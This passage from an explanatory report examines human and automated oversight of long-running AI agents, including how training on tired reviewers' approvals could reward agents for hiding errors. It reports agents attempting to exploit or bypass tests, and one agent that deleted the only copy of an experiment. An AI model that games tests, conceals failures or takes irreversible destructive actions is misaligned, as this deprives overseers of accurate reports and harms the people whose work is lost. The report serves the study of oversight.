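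These are estimates of reading time, not measurements of how long a competent review takes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, but they do not estimate how long that review would take. They add that time is only part of the problem, because people who have to approve one action after another tend to stop paying close attention, and people who no longer do the underlying work gradually lose the skill to judge it.

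### How weaker oversight could affect later training

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary sounds fluent and confident. The developer treats the approval as evidence of success and trains the agent on it. The agent then produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which makes careful review less likely in the next round.

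The first CUDA case shows how this could turn a good policy into a bad one. When the evaluator starts out 90% sure that a log showing no errors hides a failure, training produces an agent that logs its errors. If months of accurate logs lower that suspicion to 50%, the next round of training favours hiding errors.

Long tasks could strengthen the effect. Smyth and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often gives one score to a whole run, so a high score can reinforce steps that nobody checked. In a longer run, the score covers more of those steps.

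Some evidence supports parts of the loop. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers seemed to catch fewer silent defects after the agent had just succeeded, though that comparison included few people. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But they call the loop "potential" and present no experiment that follows the same evaluators and agents through several rounds of training.

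They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. The loop would also be weaker if developers did not train on routine approvals, or if they used automated judges, which don't get tired. But automated judges have their own blind spots, which training can also exploit.

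Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses errors could be given a break or further training. The missed errors would also provide evidence of what evaluators fail to notice, independent of their preferences, which belief-aware RLHF currently lacks.

### Why oversight need not keep getting worse

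An evaluator can sometimes judge the result of a long task without following the work. Desai and colleagues scored the finished software in their 1,300 runs using hidden tests, comparisons with existing programs and other checks. While designing the tasks, they had an agent search for ways to cheat, then blocked the ones it found. In 13.8% of the runs, the agents made at least one apparent attempt to exploit the test. They submitted a clear bypass in 132 runs, and the checks denied credit to all of them.

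This result shows that strong tests can work even on very long tasks, but the perfect record covers only the bypasses the researchers identified. They describe their rates as lower bounds because some exploits leave no trace. The share of runs with a clear bypass also varied greatly between models on the same tasks, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

Tests of the final state can also miss harm done along the way. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited, 75% of them irreversible. In one run that the test scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

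A record of the steps can reveal such actions, and a longer run leaves a longer record. When Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs, it found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. An independent reviewer who used the record might therefore catch many failures without any new information.

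Automated review could make this affordable. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, on human labels of correct and incorrect steps. They used it to choose among several finished attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on 89 computer-use tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on 500 software tasks. They did not train agents on Scout's scores, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would learn to exploit its errors.

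Suppose an automated judge reads every step instead of a sample, and detects any given fault 30% of the time. That chance is the same whether the run has 50 steps or 1,000, so the penalty needed to deter a fault no longer grows with length. Longer runs do produce more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of faultless 50-step runs and in almost every faultless 1,000-step run. A person would have about ten false alarms to check in the longer run, which is still far less work than reading all 1,000 steps.
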